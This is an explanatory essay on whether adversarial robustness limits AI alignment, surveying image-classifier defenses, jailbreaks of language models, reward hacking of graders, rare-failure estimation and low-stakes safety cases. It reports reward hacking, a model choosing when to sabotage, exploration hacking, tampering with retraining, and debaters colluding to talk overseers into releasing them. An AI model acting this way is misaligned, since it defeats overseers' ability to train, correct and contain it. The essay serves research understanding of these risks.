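# Is adversarial robustness the main obstacle to AI alignment? The skeptical arguments and the replies

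## What it means to say that robustness limits alignment

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep behaving correctly when a person or an automated search looks for inputs that make it fail. AI alignment means getting AI systems to act in line with human values and intentions. Some researchers think alignment depends on robustness, because nobody can safely align a powerful AI system while inputs chosen to fool it still work. Skeptics reply that alignment is possible without robustness, that other dangers are larger, or that the drawbacks of robustness outweigh its benefits.

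Developers train a machine-learning system by choosing a statistical model and running an algorithm that adjusts it until its outputs fit many examples. A trained model is useful only if it also works on inputs that were not in its training data, but it often fails on inputs that differ too much from the training examples. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier that has only ever processed cats and dogs and so cannot recognize a fish. That failure is accidental, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately chose to make a model behave wrongly. *The Hammer and the Nuke*, an essay in defense of robustness research, describes a stop sign with stickers on it that a self-driving car's vision model classifies as a "speed limit 45" sign.

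For image classifiers, robustness can be defined exactly. An attack on an image x with correct label c is a change δ to the pixel values that makes the model give x + δ a label other than c, while no pixel value moves by more than a small limit ε. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the common limit of 8/255, about 3% of the full brightness range, a change people often cannot see. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such attack exists. Researchers cannot try every change, so they run a set of strong attack algorithms and count the images the model still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better algorithm could find attacks that the others missed.

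One standard network in their study labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. The first figure measures average-case performance, meaning behavior over the inputs that normally arise, and the second measures worst-case performance, meaning behavior on the worst input an adversary could find (here, within the limit ε).

Language models have a similar weakness, and attackers don't have to keep their changes to the input small. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For instance, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to break into a car, but then explain it to a user who asks for a realistic scene in a crime novel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites a competition that found over 60,000 exploits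 against the guardrails of 19 production AI systems. The report also finds that developers have greatly increased the effort an attacker needs.

Alignment can fail without an attacker. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they train a system toward something they can measure. When that objective differs from what they want, this is called goal misspecification. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of online platforms that maximized clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment and ended up addicting many of their users.

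For language models, the stand-in is often a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to score outputs so that developers can train another model on the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes u(x, y), the true value of answer y to prompt x, which nobody observes directly, from r̂(x, y), the reward model's estimate of it. Training raises r̂. If u does not rise with it, the result is reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a reward model with a slight bias toward long answers can make a chatbot needlessly wordy.

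### Three claims under one name

The most familiar version of the robustness thesis is that people can trick a deployed model into helping with a crime, or into acting against the person it works for, even if its training gave it decent goals. How much this matters depends on what the model can do and what could stop its output from causing harm.

Another version of the claim is about the models that developers use to score, check and monitor other models. These graders make errors, as any model does. The adversary here is the training process, which has no intent. If it rewards high scores, it will tend to find the graders' errors, and the trained model may end up with goals or habits that nobody wanted.

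Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, show how quickly this can happen. They trained a small language model on competition mathematics problems, and the only reward was the score from a process reward model (a grader that scores each step of a solution). One of their graders, from the Qwen family, rates a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step. Within 100 training steps, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model was answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and so no wrong step to penalize. With another grader, Skywork, scores climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. Nobody had told the model to cheat. It was small and the problems were very hard for it, so it had little room for real improvement, and a stronger model might have done better.

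The same team also attacked the graders by searching for strings of text that raise the score of a flawed solution. A string of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) raised the smaller Skywork grader's average score from 0.237 to 0.954. The search failed on the Qwen grader, whose score fell from 0.658 to 0.437. Yet the Qwen grader, which held up best against this attack, collapsed under ordinary training, probably because the attack could only insert text into a flawed solution, while training could discard the solution altogether. A grader's robustness to one kind of search is weak evidence that it is robust to another.

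In the last version, a model can fail without an attacker or a grader. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a model that does well in training but behaves unacceptably on some input once it is in use. With enough use, that input may turn up by chance. Suppose one request in 100 million sets off dangerous behavior, and a model answers a billion requests a day. It will behave dangerously about ten times a day, though a test with a million requests would most likely have found nothing.

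Researchers have begun to measure such rare events. A model can answer the same prompt harmlessly many times and harmfully once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely the harmful answers are by building a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collecting harmful answers from it, and weighting each one by how much more or less likely the original model is to give it. This takes far fewer samples than querying the original model until it gives a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecasts of the probability of a misaligned action on the worst query were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

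*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports rare, severe behavior in every model tested, ten with downloadable weights and two frontier models. On the frontier models, however, the behavior was over-generation, meaning answers that run on far too long, which wastes computing power but is not catastrophic. There is good evidence so far that rare extremes exist and that researchers can estimate them, but much less evidence on whether any of them would be disastrous.

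The distinction between these claims matters because the problems they describe need different remedies. Filtering users' messages won't fix a reward model that an AI has learned to exploit in training, and a better reward model won't stop a user who keeps trying to deceive the AI. Evidence for one claim also doesn't automatically support another. We can learn a lot about users from sixty thousand jailbreaks, but almost nothing about graders. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment, and suggest that getting AI behavior right over all possible inputs may be even harder than getting perception right. They may well be right, but they measured image models, and extending their results to values is conjecture.

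### What proponents argue

Hendrycks and colleagues treat robustness and alignment as separate problems, alongside monitoring and the safety of a system's surroundings, but they connect the two when they discuss stand-in goals. If a neural network encodes the goal and another system has to maximize that network's output, the second system has an incentive to find and exploit the network's errors, much as an attacker finds adversarial examples. They conclude that researchers should make learned reward functions adversarially robust and test them regularly for loopholes. This is a fairly modest form of the claim about graders, because it makes robustness one of the keys to the problem, along with monitoring, and does not call it the main obstacle.

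Proponents have since added further arguments. Models trained on similar internet text may share weaknesses, so that an attack on one works on many. Today's defenses mostly train models on known attacks without fixing the underlying cause. A failed search for attacks does not prove that none exist, since people have found jailbreaks through clever wording that automated searches had missed. And a model's good values may matter little if the right input can make it misbehave at a critical moment.

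*The Hammer and the Nuke* goes further and calls robustness a necessary condition for alignment, though not a sufficient one. Its argument starts from the fact that reward signals come from physical sensors and hardware, which the system's own actions can affect. For example, a cleaning robot scored by a camera can learn to push trash under the sofa, out of the camera's view. The reward the robot receives can be written as R + ν, where R is the reward as designed and ν is the error. An outside attacker chooses ν to make the robot do badly, while the robot's own training favors actions that make ν large. The two problems are mathematically alike, except that the second has a maximum where the first has a minimum, and the robot's behavior determines which errors are possible.

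That change of sign complicates the claim that robustness brings alignment. A robot trained to perform well under hostile errors has a minimum level of performance, but it may still exploit every favorable error it can find. The essay concludes that the only kind of robustness that carries over is a guarantee that the system's actions do not depend on the state of its reward channel. Adversarial training, the standard defense for today's models, does not provide this guarantee. The essay also concedes that even a system with this guarantee would pursue R, which is only a stand-in for what people want. So one of the strongest statements of the thesis excludes much of current robustness research and does not solve goal misspecification.

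### Three ways to disagree

A skeptic can say that robustness is unnecessary because people can get safe outcomes from systems that can still be fooled, for example in low-stakes settings, where a small number of decisions cannot do serious or irreversible harm. This skeptic may also believe that robustness would be easy to achieve.

A different objection is that robustness matters less than some other problem, usually wrong goals. A skeptic who holds this view can accept that a safe system will eventually need robustness, and that robustness is worth what it takes to achieve, but objects to working on it first.

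A skeptic can also think robustness vital but argue that it cannot be achieved with reasonable effort. The research nonprofit FAR.AI came close to this position in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It expected exploitable models to make many alignment proposals fail, but rated the tractability of robustness research low to medium. Unlike people who think robustness unnecessary, anyone who holds both views has to look for alignment methods that work even when some components are exploitable, or else argue against building the systems.

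Different facts would refute each position. An effective defense that required few resources would answer the objection that robustness takes too many, but not the other two objections. A catastrophe that began with a jailbreak would seriously weaken the view that robustness is unnecessary, though wrong goals might still be the greater danger. Each objection can also apply to one version of the thesis and not to another, so someone can consistently worry little about jailbreaks and a great deal about reward models.

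### The binding constraint

To say that something else matters more is to say that it is the binding constraint. A binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would improve the outcome most, and while it remains, work on the other obstacles achieves little. The *Singapore Consensus* uses the term in discussing AI-generated child abuse imagery. It finds that the science in that area is comparatively mature, and that protection is held back by insufficient standardization and adoption and by the lack of safeguards that users cannot remove.

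To apply this reasoning to alignment, suppose for illustration that wrong goals cause a catastrophe with probability 10%, that adversarial inputs cause one with probability 1%, and that the two are independent. The chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891, so the total risk is 10.9%. Halving the risk from wrong goals lowers the total to 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or about 6.0%. Halving the risk from adversarial inputs lowers it only to 1 − 0.90 × 0.995, or about 10.5%. Even perfect robustness would leave a 10% risk, so wrong goals are the binding constraint in this example.

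Deciding where to spend money also requires knowing what each reduction in risk would cost. Halving the larger risk removes 4.95 percentage points, eleven times the 0.45 removed by halving the smaller one. Halving the smaller risk would therefore be the better use of money if it cost less than an eleventh as much.

A more serious weakness of the sum is that it treats the two routes to catastrophe as separate. If developers set a system's goals by training it against a grader, some of the 10% comes from training that exploited the grader's errors, which is a robustness failure counted under another heading. The rest comes from other causes, such as designers who asked for the wrong thing. Suppose one research program halves exploitability everywhere, in deployed models and in graders, while another halves every other source of wrong goals.

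| Share of wrong-goal risk that comes from exploited graders | Total risk after halving exploitability | Total risk after halving the other sources of wrong goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 5.5% | 10.9% |

(The table still multiplies the two probabilities as if they were independent. That is now only an approximation, since a single weakness can feed both.)

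The top row is the original example. The two programs tie when about 45% of the wrong-goal risk comes from exploited graders. Above that share, robustness becomes the binding constraint, even though exploited inputs after release still account for only 1%. The ranking therefore depends on how often systems end up with wrong goals because training fooled whatever was grading them, which can't be determined from the headline figures of 10% and 1%. The table also assumes, in the proponents' favor, that one line of research would protect both deployed models and graders. There is reason to doubt this, because the Qwen grader withstood a deliberate attack and then gave full marks to an empty sentence.

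## 2013 to 2024: what a decade of defenses for image classifiers achieved

Image classifiers are the first place to look for how much robustness research can achieve, because researchers have worked on them longest and measured their progress most carefully. The record begins with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network labeled correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r the wrong label. The search succeeded on every image they tried, with changes that people could hardly see. In one set of pictures, a leading classifier of the time labeled every altered image "ostrich."

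Random changes are far less harmful than changes chosen by a search. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still got about half the digits right after random noise had made them barely readable to people. Changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero when a search had chosen them. Harmful changes are therefore very rare among all possible small changes, but easy to find by searching.

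The altered images often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training images. The weakness was therefore not specific to one training run, and an attacker could develop an attack on one network and use it on another. Szegedy and colleagues also tried a first remedy, mixing adversarial examples into the training data of a small digit classifier. Its error on ordinary test images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without them. This improved average-case performance but did not establish whether the network could resist a new attack.

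### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this remedy into a precise objective:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label of image x, and D is the distribution that the images and labels come from. The parameters θ are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The set S contains every change δ that the attacker may make, for example all those within the 8/255 limit. The loss L grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label, and E is the average over images from D.

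The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that most increases the loss on a given image. The defender solves the outer minimization by finding parameters that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. If S contains only δ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the limit and computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit, and repeats. The training algorithm then adjusts θ on the altered images. The usual version of this method, called adversarial training,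 takes ten attack steps for every adjustment, so each adjustment requires nine times as much computation as in ordinary training, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier that kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Their model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, kept 46%. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach." However, a low value of the training objective guarantees robustness only to changes in S, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, and only if the attack has found the worst of them.

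### Why published defenses kept failing

Many other defenses from these years were much weaker than their designers had reported. Researchers test a defense by attacking it, so a poor attack makes the defense look good. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified a common cause. Standard attacks follow the gradient, and some defenses make the gradient useless, for instance by rounding pixel values or adding randomness. The attack then fails even though the adversarial examples still exist.

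An attacker who knows about the defense can get around this. If a rounding step hides the gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the model behaves randomly, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. With such techniques, the three researchers circumvented seven of the nine defenses they examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The attacks reduced the accuracy of six of the seven to between 0% and 9%, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

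Tests could also go wrong when nobody had tried to hide anything. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain one way this happens. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the probability of the top label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. One model they tested had 81.30% accuracy on ordinary images, and an attack that used this loss lowered it only to 79.67%. A combination of attacks lowered it to 40.22%. (The model's designers had used a better attack than the first one, and had reported 43.17%.)

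Croce and Hein's combination, AutoAttack, runs four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and needs no tuning for each new defense. They ran it on 49 models from recent papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 defense fell from 31.4% to 0%. The model from Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

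Defenders are at a disadvantage because they publish first, and attackers can then design an attack for that particular defense. Defenders can try such tailored attacks themselves before publishing, but they often miss what a determined outsider would find. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who broke several defenses whose designers had already tried tailored attacks. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, can also be too weak. It put one model's accuracy under attack at 18.50%, after the designers had reported 52.4%, and restarting one of the four attacks 30 times lowered the figure to 7.40%.

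### The benchmark record

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on its entries and accepts results from stronger attacks. It excludes defenses that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimization procedure on each input, because these often obstruct the attack without making the model much more robust. The CIFAR-10 figures below all use the 8/255 limit. The first two come from Croce and Hein's tests, the next two from RobustBench, and the two for 2023 from Bartoldson and colleagues. The last two are the records set by Bartoldson and colleagues and by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues in *MeanSparse* (2024).

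| Date of the method | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Main ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | Adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Additional training data |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | Additional data and a very large network |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | Better data augmentation |
| 2023 | 70.69% | Synthetic images from better generators |
| 2023 | 71.07% | A modified network design |
| April 2024 | 73.71% | More computing power and 300 million synthetic images |
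| June 2024 | 75.28% | A filter on the network's internal features |

The best result rose by about 6.5 points a year from mid-2017 to October 2020, and by about 2.6 points a year from then until June 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July 2026 that 75.28% was still the highest figure and that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Without newer entries, it is hard to tell whether researchers tried and failed to improve on that figure or moved on to other problems.

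Most of the later gains came from more adversarial training on more data. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far this could go by training models of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, then fitting formulas to predict robust accuracy from these variables. The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. They concluded that the field needed better algorithms and network designs because relying on scale alone was impractical.

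MeanSparse came two months later and needed almost no extra computing power. It takes an adversarially trained model and replaces each internal feature value close to its average with that average, which removes small variations an attacker could use. It raised the record by 1.57 points and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. This step has a zero gradient for the values it replaces, and zero gradients have made earlier defenses look stronger in tests than they were. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack gives some protection against this error, but the last gain in the table is probably a little less certain than the others.

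A perfect score may not be the right target. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the attacked images in a small study and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%. For the other tenth, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fit. The best defenses have therefore gone from 0% for an ordinary network to about 75% on a test where 90% may be the most anyone should expect. (The comparison flatters people somewhat, because the attack was designed to fool a network. An attack designed to fool people might lower their score further.)

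Results on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, look similar. DiffPure uses an image-generating model to clean each picture before classification. In 2023, when it was among the best methods, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reported its accuracy as 74% on clean images and 43% under attack with a limit of 4/255. A year later, MeanSparse reached 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under attack at the same limit. The test procedures differed, so the 19-point gain under attack is only a rough measure of progress.

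Some defenses come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label. Later attacks can't overturn a proof, but the guarantees have been weak. One such method, DensePure, certified 77.8% of ImageNet pictures against very small changes, but only 54.6% against somewhat larger ones that people still could not see.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that better training might not eliminate the extra mistakes, and proved that robustness and accuracy conflict in a simplified setting.

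A small example shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose a classifier must decide whether a label y is +1 or −1. One solid feature of the input is always +1 or −1 and matches y 90% of the time. Another 100 features are faint, and each equals 0.25y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single faint feature predicts y poorly, but the noise in the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the sign of the average matches y 99.4% of the time.

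An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.5 can make the faint features average −0.25y, and a classifier that relies on them is then right only 0.6% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of the solid feature, so a classifier that uses it alone scores 90% with or without an attack. In this example, robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by 9.4 points, and no training method can avoid that loss, because the features that allow the highest accuracy are also the ones an attacker can reverse.

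Bunzel compared robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained models of the same design. The robust models were less accurate on clean images, by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. FAR.AI calls this loss of accuracy a "robustness tax," and it gives companies a reason not to use robust models.

The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed, however. In 2019 the average robust ImageNet model was 25 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model of the time, and by 2024 the difference was under 14 points. On CIFAR-10 it fell from about 12 points to 8. Additional training data helped, and some researchers combined a robust classifier with an ordinary one. One robust ImageNet model scored 0.39 points higher than the ordinary version of its design, although Bunzel's figures for ordinary models come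 from the original training recipes, some of which have since improved. Later work has weakened the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable for photographs, but no top-ranked robust model has matched the best ordinary ones.

### Carlini's warning to language-model researchers

Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher and one of the three who broke the 2018 defenses, discussed this history in a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. By his count, researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years, and he said they had made very limited progress on one small problem. As an example, he showed a defense published that year at a top security conference. The model had 92% accuracy on ordinary images, and the designers' own attack raised it to about 100% instead of lowering it. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's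 direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

He also looked at the field's best results. In 2020 the trend had made him fairly optimistic, because extrapolating from earlier results gave roughly 90% by the time of the talk. Instead, progress leveled off.

Carlini expected language models to be harder in several ways. An image classifier has a clear objective, which is to give the original label, but nobody has a formula for deciding whether an answer explains how to build a bomb. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't adjust it smoothly by following a gradient, as with pixels. This may help defenders, but it also makes their defenses harder to test. Carlini said he could judge an image defense in two days, but doubted anyone could do the same for a language model. When someone asked whether text might be easier to defend because attackers have fewer choices, he agreed that it might,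 but worried that nobody would be able to tell when a defense had worked.

One early attempt with language models had already gone badly. In 2022 the research group Redwood Research used adversarial training to try to build a classifier that would almost never miss an injury in a piece of fiction. The training did not lower the classifier's failure rate on random samples or remove its worst failures. In about 40 minutes, a team member found a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, to which the classifier assigned a 0.10% probability of describing an injury.

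Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that they can solve without solving adversarial examples. His advice supports skeptics who think robustness is out of reach, but hardly supports those who think it is unnecessary. He told the audience that adversaries matter even to people who worry only about accidents, because a failure that a determined attacker can't cause is very unlikely to happen by chance.

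His figure of 9,000 papers probably overstates the effort that went into defense. RobustBench cites Carlini's list of all papers on adversarial examples, which includes attacks and theory as well as defenses. He also conceded that the problem may have been too hard, since the attacker has full access to the model and controls every pixel.

### Small pixel changes and real attackers

Other researchers had doubted for years that resisting tiny pixel changes was the right problem. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that few real attackers are limited to such changes. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter doesn't need the altered version to look the same. They can crop it, rotate it, cover part of it or choose a different picture. On this view, even a defense with a perfect score on CIFAR-10 would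 stop few of the attacks people have reason to carry out.

The RobustBench paper largely agrees. It calls robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient, and warns that a good score does not guarantee safety in use. The benchmark also covers only a narrow range of pixel changes, because it uses one limit on their size. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied the limit and found that nearly every defense changed rank. All ten ImageNet models in the study moved by at least two places. It also notes that the leaderboard has no test for attacks that change only a few pixels by a large amount.

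The field achieved a slow success on a narrow problem. Most published defenses were weak, but adversarial training withstood years of attacks, and its descendants now resist most of the changes the benchmark allows. Pessimists can reply that this problem was supposed to be the easy first step. Mądry and colleagues called it a stepping stone, and after more than ten years nobody has reached the 90% accuracy that people manage.

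How much this record shows about robustness in general depends on whether a model that learns to resist one kind of attack also becomes harder to fool in other ways. Croce and colleagues found some evidence that it does. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on blurred or noisy pictures and on images from other sources. But nobody had chosen those pictures to fool a model. In 2019, Tramèr and colleagues found that making a model more robust to one kind of deliberate attack can make it less robust to another, for example small pixel changes and rotations.

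## 2021: when mistakes are small and correctable, is average performance enough?

Image benchmarks score a model on the worst change an attacker can find. Whether a deployed AI system has to do well on such a test depends partly on how much harm a failure would do. If no single mistake does much harm, and developers can retrain the system on its mistakes, its average performance over a long period may be all that matters. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this idea precise in his 2021 essay *Low-stakes alignment*.

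Christiano wanted to look for a good training objective without also having to ensure that a model pursues it on every possible input. He therefore described a setting in which people care very little about any small number of decisions. In this setting, AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources away from people. If a system starts trying to, developers keep collecting data and retraining it, and its behavior changes before anything irreversible happens. A model may do badly for a while when its inputs change, but its mistakes do little harm before it adapts.

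### The regret argument

Suppose a system makes T decisions in sequence. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at decision t and then behaves in an aligned way at every later decision. The maximum harm of one decision, ρ, is the most that the choice of y can change Uₜ. The retraining delay, k, is the number of decisions that pass before developers can deploy a model that has learned from a given decision. Christiano's target is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by O(ρk√T), meaning at most some constant times ρk√T. Learning theorists call this shortfall regret.

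For the argument, he takes k = 1 and supposes that developers have a perfect objective, so they can compute Uₜ exactly. Let yₜ be the system's output and y*ₜ the output of an aligned model of similar ability. Decision t then costs Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ). The costs of all the decisions add up to the total regret, because

Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(yₜ)

Both sides describe the same course of events, in which the system has made its actual choices up to decision t and everything afterwards is aligned. For example, suppose aligned behavior throughout would be worth 100, and the value after each of three decisions is 98, 98 and 95. The losses are 2, 0 and 3, which add up to the total shortfall of 5. So developers only need each model to do nearly as well as the aligned one on the decisions it actually faces, and they can train it on those.

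The standard proof that training achieves this concerns gradient descent, which moves the parameters θ a small step against the gradient gₜ of the loss after each decision. With a step size of η, and θ* for the aligned model's parameters, the squared distance to θ* changes like this:

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² = ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) + η²‖gₜ‖²

The proof requires the loss to be convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. Then gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) is at least the current model's extra loss over the aligned model. Every decision with extra loss therefore moves the parameters toward θ*, apart from the effect of the small last term, and they can get at most D closer, where D is their starting distance. Summing over T decisions limits the regret to D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, where G is the steepest slope of the loss. The best step size, η = D/(G√T), makes this DG√T. Since G grows in proportion to ρ, the regret is O(ρ√T), and Christiano's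 target allows a further factor of k for the delay.

Neural network losses are not convex, so a step that lowers the loss can move the parameters away from θ*. Christiano had no proof of the bound for neural networks but expected it to hold roughly. He argued that if gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method must also come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and his argument requires little more than that. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this view, and he was prepared to change his mind if other experiments were not. One reader objected that people care how the AI compares with what they would use instead. That might be human workers, who could do better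 than the best model training can find.

### What the bound allows

Ignoring constants, suppose that all the decisions matter equally, so ρT is at stake in total. The system can lose at most a share k/√T of it. With k = 100, that is 10% after a million decisions and 1% after a hundred million, because the maximum loss rises tenfold while the amount at stake rises a hundredfold. Up to 10,000 decisions, the bound is at least as large as the total at stake, so it guarantees nothing. If one decision can lose everything, the bound never guarantees anything, because ρ is then the whole value at stake and the bound is k√T times that.

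Retraining delays can be very large because k counts decisions, not days. A chatbot that answers a billion requests a day and takes 30 days to retrain has a k of 30 billion, and k/√T would stay above 1 for more than two billion years. Developers could do better, at least with convex losses, by splitting the decisions into k interleaved series and training a separate model on each. This lowers the share to √(k/T), though the chatbot would still need about eight years to reach 10%. Real systems usually learn much faster, since the bound allows for the worst possible order of inputs. The bound is therefore a reason to expect retraining to work eventually, but not a good estimate of how long it will take.

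The proof also places no condition on where the inputs come from, so an attacker could choose all of them. This supports the view that robustness is unnecessary, because each successful attack becomes training data and the attacker's total gains grow more slowly than the number of attempts. However, the bound only compares the system with an aligned model that training can find. If every such model can be jailbroken, a system that is jailbroken equally often has no regret. Results from image classification suggest this could happen, since even after adversarial training, the best CIFAR-10 models remain vulnerable to many attacks.

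### Half of the problem

Christiano did not present this as a case against robustness. He divided alignment roughly into handling low-stakes situations and avoiding catastrophes, and started with low stakes because he could define that problem clearly. He also expected progress on it to help with avoiding catastrophes, because adversarial training needs a good account of what counts as a failure.

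Christiano allows a system to fail in simulated tests, but it must never cause a catastrophe in the real world. In principle, developers could run the system in every possible situation before each use and train it on any catastrophe they found. No computer could do this for a realistic system, so adversarial training takes its place. Average-case performance is enough for the half of Christiano's problem where mistakes are small and correctable, while the other half, avoiding catastrophes, is largely about robustness.

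Others have drawn stronger conclusions. A later commenter on the essay considered the low-stakes problem mostly solved, arguing that existing techniques are good enough even without a formal proof, and said the same of the search for a good objective, given Christiano's definition. Another forum commenter argued that building reliable products already solves much of alignment, because it lets people use AI for a lot of valuable work at very low risk. A skeptic about robustness can add that people can check or undo most of what AI systems produce, so the easier, low-stakes half of the problem covers most uses of AI.

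This view is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts letters but less reassuring for AI as a whole. The commenter who declares victory also observes that risk scenarios now rely more on deceptive systems that change the world abruptly. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a similar mix of views. The researcher David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he expected, but the low end of his estimate of existential risk is still 5%.

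### Making a deployment low-stakes

Developers might also be able to keep the stakes low by restricting what a system can do. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out such a plan for the UK government's AI Security Institute in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research. One copy works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center.

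The company trains the system through debate. Two models argue over an answer, and a human judge, or a model that imitates human judges, decides which one wins the reward. Training continues during use so that the system stays honest when its tasks change. A version of the system trained as a checker also debates each finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

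Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as a fully hostile system could manage. Their argument then depends on sabotage needing more bad actions than the system can fit into one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a system that behaves perfectly in nine runs out of ten, and takes ten bad actions in the other, has the same error rate and sabotages a tenth of its runs. A low average error rate is therefore weak protection against a system that can choose when to fail.

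They do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines, and they expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that early systems could do the alignment research that later systems will need, if used under careful conditions.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The argument depends on correcting mistakes through retraining, and an AI that can interfere with its own retraining could prevent that. Christiano's definition of low stakes rules this out. When a reader pointed out how much that assumes, he replied that low stakes is a claim about the problem people face, and that the claim doesn't help a training method that itself creates high stakes. Marie_DB, who co-wrote the safety case, conceded on a forum that the low-stakes claim was its weakest part, because the system might persuade people to relax the restrictions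 or tamper with its training inside the data center. A system could also preserve a bad habit by never trying the alternative that training would reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

Critics in the forum discussion of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* doubted that the restrictions would hold. One expected the debaters and the simulated judge to collude and talk a human into letting them out. Another worried that debaters would push judges into questions they had never considered, and compared this to jailbreaking a human. The restrictions were supposed to make robustness unnecessary. If the critics are right, the restrictions work only when the judges and guards are hard to fool.

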